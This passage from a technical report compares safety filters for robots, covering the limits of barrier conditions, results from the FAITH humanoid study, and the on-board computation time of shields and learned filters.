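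Designers can instead simplify the model of the robot, for example by assuming that it can change its velocity instantly. A barrier condition for such a model limits the robot's speed towards a wall to α times its distance from the wall. With α = 5 per second, a robot moving at 1 m/s doesn't have to slow down until it is 20 cm away. The wheeled robot needs 25 cm to stop, so it would crash even if it had obeyed the condition until then.

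In the FAITH study, a filter of this kind kept a simulated humanoid safe in 94.8% of walks with α = 5. Lowering α to 0.1 raised this to 99.95%, the same as with the learned filter, but the robot earned about 8% less reward. After a push, even the strictest setting failed in 15% of runs, because a stumbling robot can't follow the velocity that the filter commands.

### Computation time on board

The shield with the most complete proof averages 0.41 ms per check on a laptop processor, well within the 6 ms the arm has between decisions. It is this fast because it represents the arm and the person as simple capsule shapes. Some checks take longer than the average, so a designer who relies on such a shield has to measure the slowest case on the robot's own computer.

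X-Safe needs more powerful hardware than the learned filters. It can run up to 12 rounds of more than a thousand collision checks for each action, and Beaudin and colleagues used a desktop computer with an RTX 5090 graphics card. The learned filters on both legged robots make a decision every 20 ms, and the Go2 ran its policy and filter on a small onboard computer, a Jetson Nano. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their filter network with a search through 1,025 sampled actions, the search took 18 times as long in their small test problems.

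The drifting car has the least time to spare. The controller that carries out the filtered plan averages 48 ms on a laptop and must finish within 50 ms, so a slightly slower computer on a physical car would miss the deadline. For the humanoid, the main obstacle is the lack of a proof that its safety critic is right. A faster computer could run a larger critic, but without that proof the result would still be an estimate.
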